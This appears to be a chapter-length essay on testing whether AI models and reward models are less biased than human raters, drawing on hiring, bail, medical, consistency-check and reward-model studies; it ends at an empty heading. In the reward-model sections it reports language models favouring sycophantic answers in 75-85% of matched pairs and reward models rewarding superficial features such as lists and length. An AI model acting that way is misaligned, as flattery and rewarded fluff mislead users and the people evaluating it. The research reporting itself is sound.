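A firm doesn't have to wait for its recruiters to lapse. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared two algorithms for choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, finance and data science at a Fortune 500 company. The standard algorithm ranks applicants by their estimated chance of getting and accepting an offer. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for applicants unlike those in its training data. In simplified form,

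score = estimated chance + 1.96 × uncertainty of the estimate.

An applicant with an estimated chance of 20% and an uncertainty of 2 points scores 23.9. One with an estimated chance of 15% and an uncertainty of 6 points scores 26.8, so the exploring algorithm would select this applicant for an interview first. The interview result then becomes part of the training data, and the bonus for similar applicants shrinks.

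Both algorithms learned from applications made in 2016 and 2017, then chose among 39,947 later ones. About 13% of these came from Black or Hispanic applicants.

| | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Women interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

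Both algorithms seem to choose more suitable applicants than the recruiters do, but one raises the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees and the other lowers it. Better average results therefore don't show how a model treats a particular group. A group's share of interviews doesn't show this either, because the right share depends on how many suitable applicants each group has.

Borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview but a strict one would not, provide more direct evidence. Among them, those with high scores from the exploring algorithm were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This suggests that strict recruiters were turning away some Black and Hispanic applicants whom the firm's interviewers would have accepted.

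### Outcomes that nobody sees

The hire rates for the two algorithms are estimates because the company interviewed only about 5% of applicants, and nobody knows how the others would have done. This is the selective labels problem. Li and colleagues approached it in three ways.

The first comparison covered only applicants who had interviews. The firm was much more likely to hire those who scored highly on either algorithm. Recruiters' apparent preference for an applicant was almost unrelated to whether the firm hired them. But this comparison may be unfair to the recruiters, who could have rejected the worst applicants before the interviews.

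Another method gives more weight to the kinds of applicants whom recruiters seldom interviewed. Suppose an algorithm would interview all of 200 applicants, 100 from each of two backgrounds. Recruiters interviewed 10 applicants from the first background, and the firm hired 4 of them. They interviewed 50 from the second, and the firm hired 10. Each interviewee from the first background represents ten applicants, and each from the second represents two. The weighted estimate is 40 + 20 = 60 hires from 200 interviews, or 30%, compared with 14 out of 60, or 23%, without the weights.

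These weights are valid only if the interviewees are typical of applicants with the same recorded details. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that selects 50 theatre graduates for interview when recruiters interviewed only five. If the recruiters picked those five because of strengths that the records omit, the algorithm will overestimate the other 45.

The third method tests whether recruiters could spot strengths that the data missed. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot hidden strengths, the few applicants who got past a strict recruiter should have done better in interviews than those chosen by a lenient one, but they did no better. The researchers think this is plausible because recruiters never met the applicants and had little information beyond what was in the data.

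Cowgill's coin toss avoids the problem for applicants the algorithm approved. Neither study shows much about applicants that both the algorithm and the recruiters would reject. A bias shared by the algorithm and the recruiters could therefore go undetected, though this doesn't affect which of them is less biased, since they treat these applicants the same way.

Selective labels are a bigger concern in bail decisions, because judges may notice things in court that aren't in the records. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* summarises a study of these decisions by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. Their algorithm predicted each defendant's risk without using race.

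Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges who handled similar cases. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. An evaluator can start with the 90 released by the lenient judges and count the ten the algorithm rated riskiest as jailed. That leaves 80 people, as many as the strict judges released, and the records show what all 80 did. If 12 of them missed court, compared with 16 of the 80 whom the strict judges released, the algorithm was better than the strict judges at selecting whom to jail.

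This method can test only decisions stricter than those of the lenient judges, because it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even those judges jailed. Within this limit, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that an algorithm could improve on the decisions of judges, who released many of the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the algorithm might also reduce racial disparities.

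Comparing decisions at the same release rate is important because a judge who releases more people may value liberty more rather than misjudge risk. In a study of 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City, the economist Ashesh Rambachan looked for choices that no consistent weighing of costs and benefits could explain. At least 32% of the judges made such choices, as Courthouse News reports in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is evidence of error in the judges' predictions, but an evaluator would still have to check whether a particular algorithm makes fewer errors for each group.

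### Outcomes with a bias of their own

Even an outcome that exists for everyone can be a poor measure of the target. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a 2019 study of an algorithm for allocating health resources, in which Obermeyer and colleagues found that using health costs as a measure of illness can disadvantage Black patients. Costs reflect the care people receive, so patients who get less care than they need seem healthier than they are.

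In a hypothetical case, patients in groups A and B are equally ill and each need $10,000 worth of care a year. Patients in group B have worse access to care and receive only $7,000 worth. Raters judge group B's needs to be $500 lower than group A's, and a model estimates them to be $2,000 lower.

| | Gap between groups | Error measured against costs | Error measured against illness |
|---|---|---|---|
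| Raters | $500 | $2,500 | $500 |
| Model | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

The model seems less biased than the raters when measured against costs, but it is four times as biased as they are when measured against illness. In the formula at the start of the section, u is −$3,000 for everyone in group B, and the model's errors tend to be in the same direction.

The hiring studies also depend on outcomes that may be unfair, because managers or interviewers decide who gets an offer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results show whether algorithms can improve a firm's decisions by the firm's own standards. Performance reviews after hiring have the same problem, since managers write those too. Lines of code depend less on opinion, but they are a crude measure of a programmer's value.

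Cowgill's theory allows for unfair grading as well as unfair selection. Let δ be the share of Type 1's successes that interviewers fail to credit. The algorithm then picks Type 1 only if

q·(1 − δ)·p₁ > (1 − q)·p₀.

Because q is at most one half, this can't be true when the pass rates are 60% and 40% and δ is above one third, however noisy the recruiters are. The interviewers' bias then makes the better candidates look worse, and the algorithm learns to rank them lower.

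Sometimes researchers can find an outcome closer to the target. Doctors grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, but Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The cause of the extra pain could be outside the knee, or the grades could miss damage that the X-rays show. In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. The data came from people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the training group had 2,877 people and the validation group had 1,295. The network also learned to predict 19 features visible on the X-rays.

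*Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network predicted pain 61% better than traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity. Suppose, for example, that Black patients' average pain score is 10 points worse. If comparing patients with the same grade reduces the gap to 9 points, the grades account for 1 point. If comparing patients with the same network score reduces it to 5, the network accounts for 5.

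This suggests that the usual grades leave out some visible causes of pain, and that these causes are more common or more severe in Black patients. The fault may be in the grading scale rather than in how radiologists apply it, so comparing a model's grades with theirs would not reveal it.

The reference point here is patients' own reports of pain. If two groups describe the same pain differently, the network will learn that difference. X-rays might also contain clues to a patient's race, and the network could then predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything in the knee that causes it. Researchers would need to rule this out before treating the smaller gap as proof of a less biased measure.

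### Judgments without an outcome

For many judgments, no later event shows who was right. A platform could count how many readers report a comment as offensive, but each report is another person's judgment. In the dialect example, readers who don't know dialect B would probably report the same 100 comments that the raters misread, so counting reports would again favour the imitator.

A user's approval of a chatbot's answer is another label of helpfulness, and it may reflect the same preference for long answers as the raters' labels. Some parts of helpfulness do have outcomes, such as whether a program runs or a repair works. An evaluator can use these outcomes to compare a model with its raters, but a model that is less biased than its raters about code may still be as biased as they are about tone or political balance.

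Even when an outcome exists, it may settle only part of the question. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes factual predictions from the normative judgments people base on them. Whether a defendant will reoffend is a factual question, but deciding whether a given risk justifies jail depends on values. Court records can therefore help show that a model predicts reoffending with less bias than judges do, but not that it balances liberty and safety more fairly. When no outcome is available, an evaluator can still check whether a model's answers to related questions are compatible.

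## What do consistency checks prove?

A football team can't win the World Cup without getting past the group stage. If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage, we know before the tournament that at least one forecast is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method for testing models whose answers people can't verify.

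A check needs a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers. Whenever the questions stand in relation P, the correct answers must stand in relation Q. In the football example, P is "the first event can't happen without the second", and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". The evaluator looks for questions x₁, x₂, … where

P(x₁, x₂, …) is true but Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) is false,

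where f(x) is the model's answer to x. Each such case proves that the model is wrong about at least one of the questions, but not which one. If the evaluator finds no such case, the answers may still all be wrong. The reference point is the rule that P implies Q, so a violation is convincing only if the rule is certain.

### Chess programs that contradict themselves

Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and people can't say what the right rating is. But the rules of chess make some positions equivalent. For example, rotating the board changes nothing if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change who is expected to win. Fluri and colleagues compared Leela's ratings for hundreds of thousands of pairs of equivalent positions.

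| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

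Large contradictions were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put Black's chance at 0% after Black made it. Having Leela examine eight times as many continuations reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search that targeted failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

A model can therefore be much better than people at a task and still make mistakes that a beginner could recognise. Leela's contradictions prove that it makes errors, but they aren't evidence that people make fewer.

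### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models from 2023 on questions about the future. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. GPT-3.5-turbo missed this total by more than 20 points on 52.6% of questions, and GPT-4 on 10.9%. Both did worse on a rule about conditional probabilities, which GPT-3.5-turbo seriously violated in 68.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 58.8%.

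The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo on bail decisions, using the records of 1,560 real suspects and altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. At least one decision in each of these pairs must be wrong, but the test doesn't show whether the model was too harsh on the original suspect or too lenient on the altered one.

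Another legal model, which predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation, erred more in one direction than the other. When the researchers reworded the fact that most influenced the model's prediction, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions.

These results are old, and later models have been only partly better. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten rules to newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the early reasoning model o1-mini. A model failed a check if its contradiction was at least as bad as giving two opposite outcomes a total probability of 110%. By this stricter standard, o1-mini failed the test with opposite outcomes on 58% of questions from forecasting websites and 52% of questions based on news articles. Current models are far more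 capable, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the measure and the set of questions. Errors on a general knowledge exam predicted forecasting error less well, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55. But some individual consistency rules were useless for predicting accuracy, and a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of them.

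When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove violations of one consistency rule, the forecasts obeyed that rule better but did not reliably follow other rules better or become more accurate. Better models are probably both more consistent and more accurate, without one causing the other.

### Why a uniform bias passes

Suppose a teacher takes one point off every essay by a student in group B. The teacher still gives two copies of one student's essay the same mark, and never raises a mark because an essay contains an extra mistake. If the teacher ranks one essay above a second and the second above a third, the first also ranks above the third. Some comparisons between the groups are wrong, but none of them contradict each other. The marks would all be correct if group B's essays were one point worse than they are.

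A valid consistency check can reject a set of labels only if they could not all be correct. Raters who share a bias therefore pass every check if their labels could all be correct. The checks can catch a shared bias only if it produces a pattern that correct answers could never have.

In the dialect example, a reasonable rule is that adding an insult to a comment can't make it less offensive. The accurate model and the imitator can both satisfy this rule, even though the imitator misclassifies the disputed comments in dialect B. To detect the imitator's errors, the evaluator would need a rule that the dialect itself must not affect the result. Tests that alter one irrelevant feature assume such a rule, but it doesn't follow from logic alone.

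### Why noise makes raters look worse

Suppose an evaluator asks raters whether each comment is offensive and later asks whether it is acceptable, and the raters slip independently on 10% of their answers. They contradict themselves when they slip on exactly one of the two questions, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. At least one of the two answers in each contradiction is wrong, so at least 9% of all answers must be wrong.

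| | Contradictory pairs | Error rate this proves | Actual error rate | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rater | 18% | at least 9% | 18% | 20 points |
| Imitator | 0% | none | 10% | 25 points |
| Accurate model | 0% | none | 0% | 0 points |

A simple count of contradictions therefore makes the imitator look better than the raters, although the imitator's gap between the dialects is wider. The count also can't distinguish the dialects, because raters contradict themselves on 18% of comments in each, even though they misread nothing in dialect A.

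The solution is to ask each question many times and compare the average answers. Slips then cancel out, and only contradictions that consistently go in one direction remain. In the example, raters call 34% of comments offensive under the first wording and 34% unacceptable under the second. The contradiction disappears, as it should, because the raters' misreadings don't depend on the wording.

Fluri and colleagues separated randomness from the effect of wording by asking a language model exactly the same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the serious contradictions they had found between paraphrases. Repeating questions is harder with people, who may remember their earlier answers. An evaluator can instead give different wordings to randomly chosen groups of raters and compare the groups' averages.

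This works when the rule says that two answers should be equal, but under other rules, combining different people's answers can create contradictions. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. So for a rule about rankings, the evaluator has to average repeated answers from the same rater.

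### What a remaining contradiction is worth

A contradiction between averages proves a minimum amount of bias without any trusted labels. Suppose raters give an essay 70 marks on average when the form asks how many marks it earns, and 60 when the form asks how many to take off. A model gives it 65 and 63. The correct mark, t, is the same for both forms. Averaged over the two forms, the squared bias is

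(average mark − t)² + (half the difference between the forms)².

For the raters this is (65 − t)² + 25, and for the model it is (64 − t)² + 1. We can calculate the second term without knowing t. The model is less biased than the raters if t is below 76.5. If the raters had averaged 65 on both forms and the model 64, the model would be less biased only if t were below 64.5. The raters' greater inconsistency therefore widens the range of t for which the model is less biased, but whether it is less biased still depends on t.

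Consistency alone would answer the question in the unusual case where the model and the raters had the same average over both forms. The first terms would then be equal, and the more consistent of the two would be less biased whatever the correct mark was. The result would cover only the essays and forms in the test, and a bias common to both forms would remain.

### Do raters follow a strict rule?

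Raters can share a bias that does break a rule. People who check summaries of documents often use a strict definition, under which a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. If supported sentences are labelled 1 and unsupported ones 0, the correct label for the whole summary is the minimum of its sentence labels. If one of three sentences is unsupported, the minimum is 0, although the average is 0.67.

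Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people's labels behave like the minimum or the average. Their four datasets had only one human label per summary, so they used five language models to judge the individual sentences. In two of the datasets, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the minimum for all five judges. In the largest dataset, with 20,000 summaries, the correlations for the most accurate judge were 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the minimum. In the other two datasets, the average did better for only three of the five judges.

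Mistakes by the language models could produce the same pattern, because wrongly rejecting one sentence reduces the minimum to 0. A judge that wrongly rejects 10% of good sentences will reject about 41% of faithful five-sentence summaries. So the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with a person's labels for 492 sentences, and calculated that the judges made few enough errors for the test to work.

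A reviewer also checked samples of summaries that people had called faithful but that contained sentences all five judges rejected. In the two datasets with the clearest pattern, the reviewer agreed with the judges on 46 of 55 such sentences. This is good evidence that people had overlooked real errors, though it relies on the reviewer's judgment as well as on logic.

Overlooking errors in this way is a bias towards leniency, and a model that copied it would score higher on a test against these labels. The leniency is an error because it conflicts with the written definition. If the instructions had asked for an overall impression, many of the same labels could have been correct.

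### Reworded moral dilemmas

People did better than models on a different check. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. In one version, the question is whether you would leave the call to help. In another, it is whether you would stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

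Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes their four experiments. In the first, the models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas. Unlike the people, the models leaned towards "no" even when the question was reworded to reverse what "no" meant. The researchers found the same difference in a second experiment with 474 new participants and in a third with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

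Noise can't explain a lean in one direction across many dilemmas, so on this measure the models were more biased than people. The cause is less clear, because a model that leans toward "no" on yes-or-no questions may be favouring the verdict, the word itself, or the last option, which is usually "no". Newer frontier models seem to answer more consistently across different wordings when they can use a graded scale, while small open models still have trouble.

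The models also preferred inaction to action, more strongly than people did. This is harder to call an error, because someone who believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it may deny that two versions of a dilemma are equivalent if one requires action and the other doesn't. The check assumes that both versions should get the same answer, so a failed check would not convince that person that the models were wrong.

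The last experiment suggests that the biases came from training the model as a chatbot, since Llama 3.1 showed neither bias before that training and both afterwards. A model trained to give answers that people approve of can therefore end up with a bias that people don't show when they face the dilemmas themselves. However, the participants were not the people who had rated the chatbot's answers, and raters may want a chatbot to be more cautious than they would be. Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases.

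### Training on consistency instead of labels

If raters' labels contain biases, developers could try to train a model without them. In 2022, Burns and others introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for the answer in a language model's internal activity. It turns each question into two statements, one that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no". It then searches for a pattern in the activity that gives the two statements probabilities p and q with the lowest possible value of

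(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero if one of them is 0, which prevents the method from answering 50% to everything. But any clear yes-or-no property can satisfy both conditions, so "a conservative would agree with this" satisfies them just as well as "this is true".

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, adds a requirement that the labels for different questions fit together. The method uses a pretrained model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training on people's judgments. It gives a set of labels the score

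U = α × (sum of log Pᵢ) − I,

where Pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the label of item i after seeing all the other items with their labels. I counts the contradictions, and α sets how much the first term matters. Labels score well if the model can guess each one from the rest. Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method searches step by step.

1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight.
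2. Pick another item, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model thinks most likely in view of the others.
3. If two labels contradict each other, try every consistent pair of labels for those items and choose the pair with the best score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T gets smaller as the search goes on.
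5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train the model on the resulting labels.

Accepting some changes for the worse helps the search escape from a poor set of early labels. The contradiction term prevents a different failure, in which every item gets the same label and all the labels are easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed that term, this failure almost always happened on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers, but rarely on a test of common misconceptions.

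The table shows how accurate models were with labels from each source. Contrast-consistent search doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so the table reports the better of two versions, which gives the method an advantage.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | ICM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
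| Which chatbot answer is better? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

The third row reports a higher score without human training labels, but the test measured agreement with other human labels. The data came from the Alpaca collection, and the reference for each pair of answers was a majority vote of four people. The human training labels came from one person per pair, so they contained more noise than the reference. A method that only avoided this noise could gain 2.5 points while sharing every bias of the majority.

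The tests in the second and fourth rows are better evidence, because their correct answers don't depend on what raters believe. Many people share the misconceptions in the second test, yet the model could usually tell them from the truth. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the pretrained model may already have seen material from public tests, and they could not check its training data. In the fourth test, the five people the researchers recruited were right only 60% of the time, far less often than ICM.

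Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. A reward model from Claude 4 Opus scored both chatbots. That reward model probably learned from human preferences, in which case a good score again shows that the chatbot agrees with people, not that it is free of their biases.

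### Finding something other than the truth

ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up rule that the better of two poems is the one containing the word "sun". ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun.

This was a failure because the researchers had defined the sun poems as better. If the preference had been a quirk of the raters, ignoring it would have been a success. Training without labels can therefore remove biases peculiar to a group of raters. It protects much less against biases common in the text the model learned from, because these may be as prominent as the truth.

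Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical reason. They prove that, under a worst-case assumption, accuracy has a guaranteed minimum, which is highest when the pretrained model's expectations are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. So the information that seems to have no source is already in the pretrained model. They caution that raising this minimum doesn't make a method the best one in practice.

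Their example about sauces shows that the most coherent set of answers can leave out the most popular answer to a question. Suppose 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Another 35% have mustard on their burgers, but half of them have ketchup on their fries and half have something else. Mustard is the most popular burger sauce, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent set of answers because it is the most common combination (30%, against 17.5% for mustard with ketchup). A widespread prejudice could be the most coherent set of answers for the same reason, if people who hold one part of it usually hold the rest.

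Methods of this kind found the wrong thing in a stress test published in February 2026. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and for which side they favoured. The two sets of labels were unrelated. When the researchers asked for accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. With online comments, most methods meant to detect sexual content tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual content.

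A less realistic test used pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong. The researchers picked a solution at random and added a remark that a character agreed with it. This made most methods over 10 points less accurate. Adding punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, presumably because punctuation is less prominent in the model than someone's opinion.

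Canavan and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search and a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier answers. They didn't test ICM itself, which might do better. But ICM's score has no term for truth either, and a political leaning can make labels easy to predict from one another. The researchers warn that such a failure could go unnoticed in practice, because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

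### Whose biases does the pretrained model have?

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, report more encouraging results for ICM. They tested models on 8,094 statements that combine a human right with one of 213 identities, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted a failure when a model didn't affirm the right. Pretrained models failed on 11.97% of the statements, chatbots on 9.85% and ICM on 4.1%. The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

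This test measures answers against the principle that everyone has the same rights, not against raters' votes, so the result is more relevant than agreement with raters would be. But the expected answer appears to be "true" for every statement, so a method that labelled everything "true" would get a perfect score. ICM favours labels that are easy to predict from one another, which may explain part of its advantage. A fairer test would include false statements about the same groups.

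Pretraining can also leave a bias that later labels don't remove. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in reward models' values to the pretrained models they started from, and reports that these differences persisted when the researchers trained the reward models on the same preference data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases and found that they originate mainly in pretraining. The bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in Llama is an exception because it appeared only after chatbot training.

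In the dialect example, the majority's labels and the correct ones are each consistent, so ICM would choose between them by how well the pretrained model predicts each set. If the model was trained on a lot of text by speakers of dialect B, it may have learned what the disputed words mean and label the comments correctly. If it was trained mostly on outsiders' reactions to those words, it may repeat the raters' mistake even though it was never trained on their labels.

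## What does changing one feature of the input reveal?

Suppose an evaluator pads a chatbot's answer with phrases that add nothing. The original and padded versions are a matched pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in one feature that should not change the judgment. However good the answer is, both versions should get the same rating, so a judge who consistently prefers one is biased. The evaluator can detect this bias without trusted labels or later outcomes, but only if the feature really is irrelevant and nothing else has changed.

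### A difference that should be zero

Let y₁ be the version with the feature and y₀ the version without it. As before, a judge's label is g = f + e, where f is the target and e is the judge's error. The effect of the feature on the judge is

τ = average of [g(y₁) − g(y₀)] = average of [f(y₁) − f(y₀)] + average of [e(y₁) − e(y₀)].

If the feature is irrelevant, the first term on the right is zero and τ measures the judge's bias towards the feature. The target cancels for each judge, so we can measure the model's bias and the raters' bias separately, rather than only the difference between them. Treating part of the raters' error as part of the target no longer changes the result, because anything added to the target must be the same for both versions of the input.

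Judges often choose between the two versions instead of scoring them. An unbiased judge should then choose each version half the time. If raters choose the padded version in 62% of pairs and a model chooses it in 45%, the raters lean 12 points towards length and the model leans 5 points against it, so the model is less biased about length.

This conclusion can hold even if the feature is somewhat relevant. As with flag rates, the threshold is the midpoint between the two judges, so the model is less biased if the padded version deserves to win in fewer than 53.5% of pairs.

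The model and the raters must judge the same pairs. Suppose the model and every rater favour longer answers by 5 points on factual questions and by 25 points on requests for advice. If requests for advice make up 80% of the raters' pairs and 20% of the model's, the raters' average bias is 21 points and the model's is 9, although their biases are identical on each type of question.

Even when a model and people judge the same pairs, how often they choose the padded version depends on how consistent their preference is as well as how strong it is. A reward model that scores every padded version 0.1 points higher will choose the padded version every time. People with an equally slight preference might choose it only about 52.5% of the time, the rate that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a difference of 0.1.

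### Rewriting the answer twice

Ordinary data rarely contain pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. Longer answers, for example, often contain more information. An evaluator can ask a language model to rewrite each answer with one feature changed, but the rewrite may change other features too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They tested whether a reward model cared if a review started with a vowel, which should make no difference. They then added typos only to reviews that did start with a vowel. When they asked GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else, it corrected the typos as well. One review received these scores:

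| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the first two rows suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the last two rows gives the correct answer, zero, because GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both. Over the whole dataset, the false effect grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

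Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting works under two assumptions: the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. Changing length could easily violate the first assumption, if lengthening an answer adds a fact or shortening it removes one.

For several leading reward models, ordinary comparisons gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. They also tested a reward model designed to be less biased by length than an earlier one. It had improved less than the ordinary comparison implied, and may have started to penalise complexity.

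### Five features, judged by people and models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare AI judges with people. It tested five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and rewrote it again to remove the feature. The two rewrites formed the pair.

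Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted. Most of the judges were online workers, but the researchers judged the vague answers, which were about technical research. Four reward models judged the same pairs, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers calculated two figures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from that of the human majority. A model can have the same skew as people and still be highly miscalibrated. If the model and the human majority each chose the longer version in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs, both would have a skew of 50% and the miscalibration would be 100%.

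On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in over half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on superficial features. But they use human preference as the standard, and say that a model should ideally favour the response with the added feature about as often as people do. If the feature is irrelevant, an ideal model would favour that response half the time, whatever people prefer.

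| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Reward models' distance from 50% | People's distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 10.1 points | 16.3 points |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 2.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 39.5 points | About the same |

By the 50% standard, the reward models were less biased than people about jargon, though they disagreed with people about it more than half of the time. They also seem slightly less biased about length, but each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the difference is too small to be sure of.

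People may have had good reasons for their choices, because padding wastes a reader's time and jargon makes an answer harder to understand. The midpoint between the two skews for jargon is 34.2%, so people were less biased than the reward models if the version with jargon should have been chosen less often than that. The 50% standard is least suitable for vagueness, because a vague answer to a technical question is usually worse.

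Structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five, at about 13%, because people and reward models both strongly preferred lists. That preference is justified if lists make answers better. Otherwise, it was the largest bias in the table, and comparing the models with human preferences would not have revealed it.

The sycophancy results are clearer evidence against some of the models. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, while the three general-purpose language models chose it in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

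Bharadwaj and colleagues also report the average correlation between the features and each judge's choices, which was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The figure for people averages over features they liked, such as lists, and others they disliked, such as jargon, so it doesn't mean they were nearly neutral.

### Were these the model's raters?

To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was labelled as the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could have learned from these patterns to treat lists and jargon as signs of quality. But the answers in each pair were not matched on other features, so the structured answers may also have been better in other ways.

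The paper describes these labels as the choices of human annotators, but most of them probably came from other AI systems. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that people labelled 17% of the original collection of about 82,000 pairs, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and another reward model labelled the remaining 73%. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the collection, so the proportions in their sample may differ.

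The online workers in the experiment were not the raters whose labels trained the models, and they seem to have had different preferences. They chose jargon in only 20.9% of pairs, while the training labels slightly favoured it. A reward model that is less biased than these workers could still be more biased than its own raters, or the reverse. To compare a model with its raters, an evaluator would have to show the matched pairs to those same raters, or to new ones from the same pool with the same instructions.

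### Repairing the model with altered answers

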